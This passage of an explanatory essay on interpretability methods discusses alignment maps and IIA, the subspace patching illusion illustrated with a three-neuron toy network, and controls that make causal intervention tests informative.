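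But the restriction needs a justification, which a good result under it doesn't provide. Researchers usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. If $L$ were one of them, a network that uses $L$ could fail the linear test. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

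The structure of transformers gives some support for linear maps. Attention heads and MLP layers read the residual stream by rescaling it and then multiplying it by a matrix. The next head or MLP layer can therefore read a variable in a linear subspace almost directly, but it probably can't read one that takes an eight-layer network to extract. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps when the claim is about what the next layer reads, but a weaker one when several later layers could decode the information together.

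Researchers can compare trained and random networks at several levels of map complexity instead of choosing a single limit. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, maps with one or two non-linear layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. If a trained network can reach a given score with a simpler map than a random network needs, that is better evidence than a perfect score alone.

### The subspace patching illusion

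Even a linear map can pass for the wrong reason. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion that can occur when researchers swap activations along a single direction. A small network can illustrate it. Its input is a number $x$, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy information from a run on 5:

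| What we copy | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both swaps change the output to 5, but the last one doesn't involve the neuron that the network uses. It swaps along a direction that combines two other neurons. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is normally 0. The swap takes the difference from the first neuron and puts half of it into the second, which activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. If we hold the second neuron at 0, the network still works normally, but this swap has no effect.

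Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in language models, on the IOI task and in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply has some merit, because any swap combines parts of two runs and can produce an unusual activation even when the explanation is right. But the small network shows that an explanation can be wrong even when a linear swap gives the right output. It doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

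### What makes an intervention test informative

An intervention is strong evidence for an explanation only if the prediction it tests could easily have failed. Fixing the prediction beforehand helps, including which latents will be changed, at which layers and by how much. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan rhymes using two conditions that could have failed. The model had to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation had to affect which word it wrote. If researchers instead try many layers and report the largest effect, they should run the same search on unrelated latents and compare the largest effects.

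The test should also differ from whatever researchers used to fit the explanation. Testing on new inputs can show whether an alignment map has memorised its training examples, but a map that computes the algorithm itself can also succeed on new inputs. A harder test would fit the map using swaps of one variable at a time, then test it by swapping two variables together. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that changing the interventions also changes the claim under test. An explanation that holds when researchers swap each internal coordinate with 10% probability may not hold at 50%.

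A randomised control shows whether passing a causal test depends on anything the network has learned. With a flexible enough map, IIA reached 100% even on random Pythia models, so that score was no evidence of a learned mechanism. For attribution graphs, researchers could train a transcoder on a model with random weights and check whether the resulting graphs predict ablations just as well. If they did, a correlation of 0.72 would be weak evidence about what the trained model had learned.

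Even a test with all these safeguards covers only the interventions that researchers tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also give the example of changing an activation to make a model refuse a harmful request. If this works, it shows that the change causes refusals under the conditions tested. But the model may normally refuse by some other mechanism, and the change may not work against a new jailbreak.
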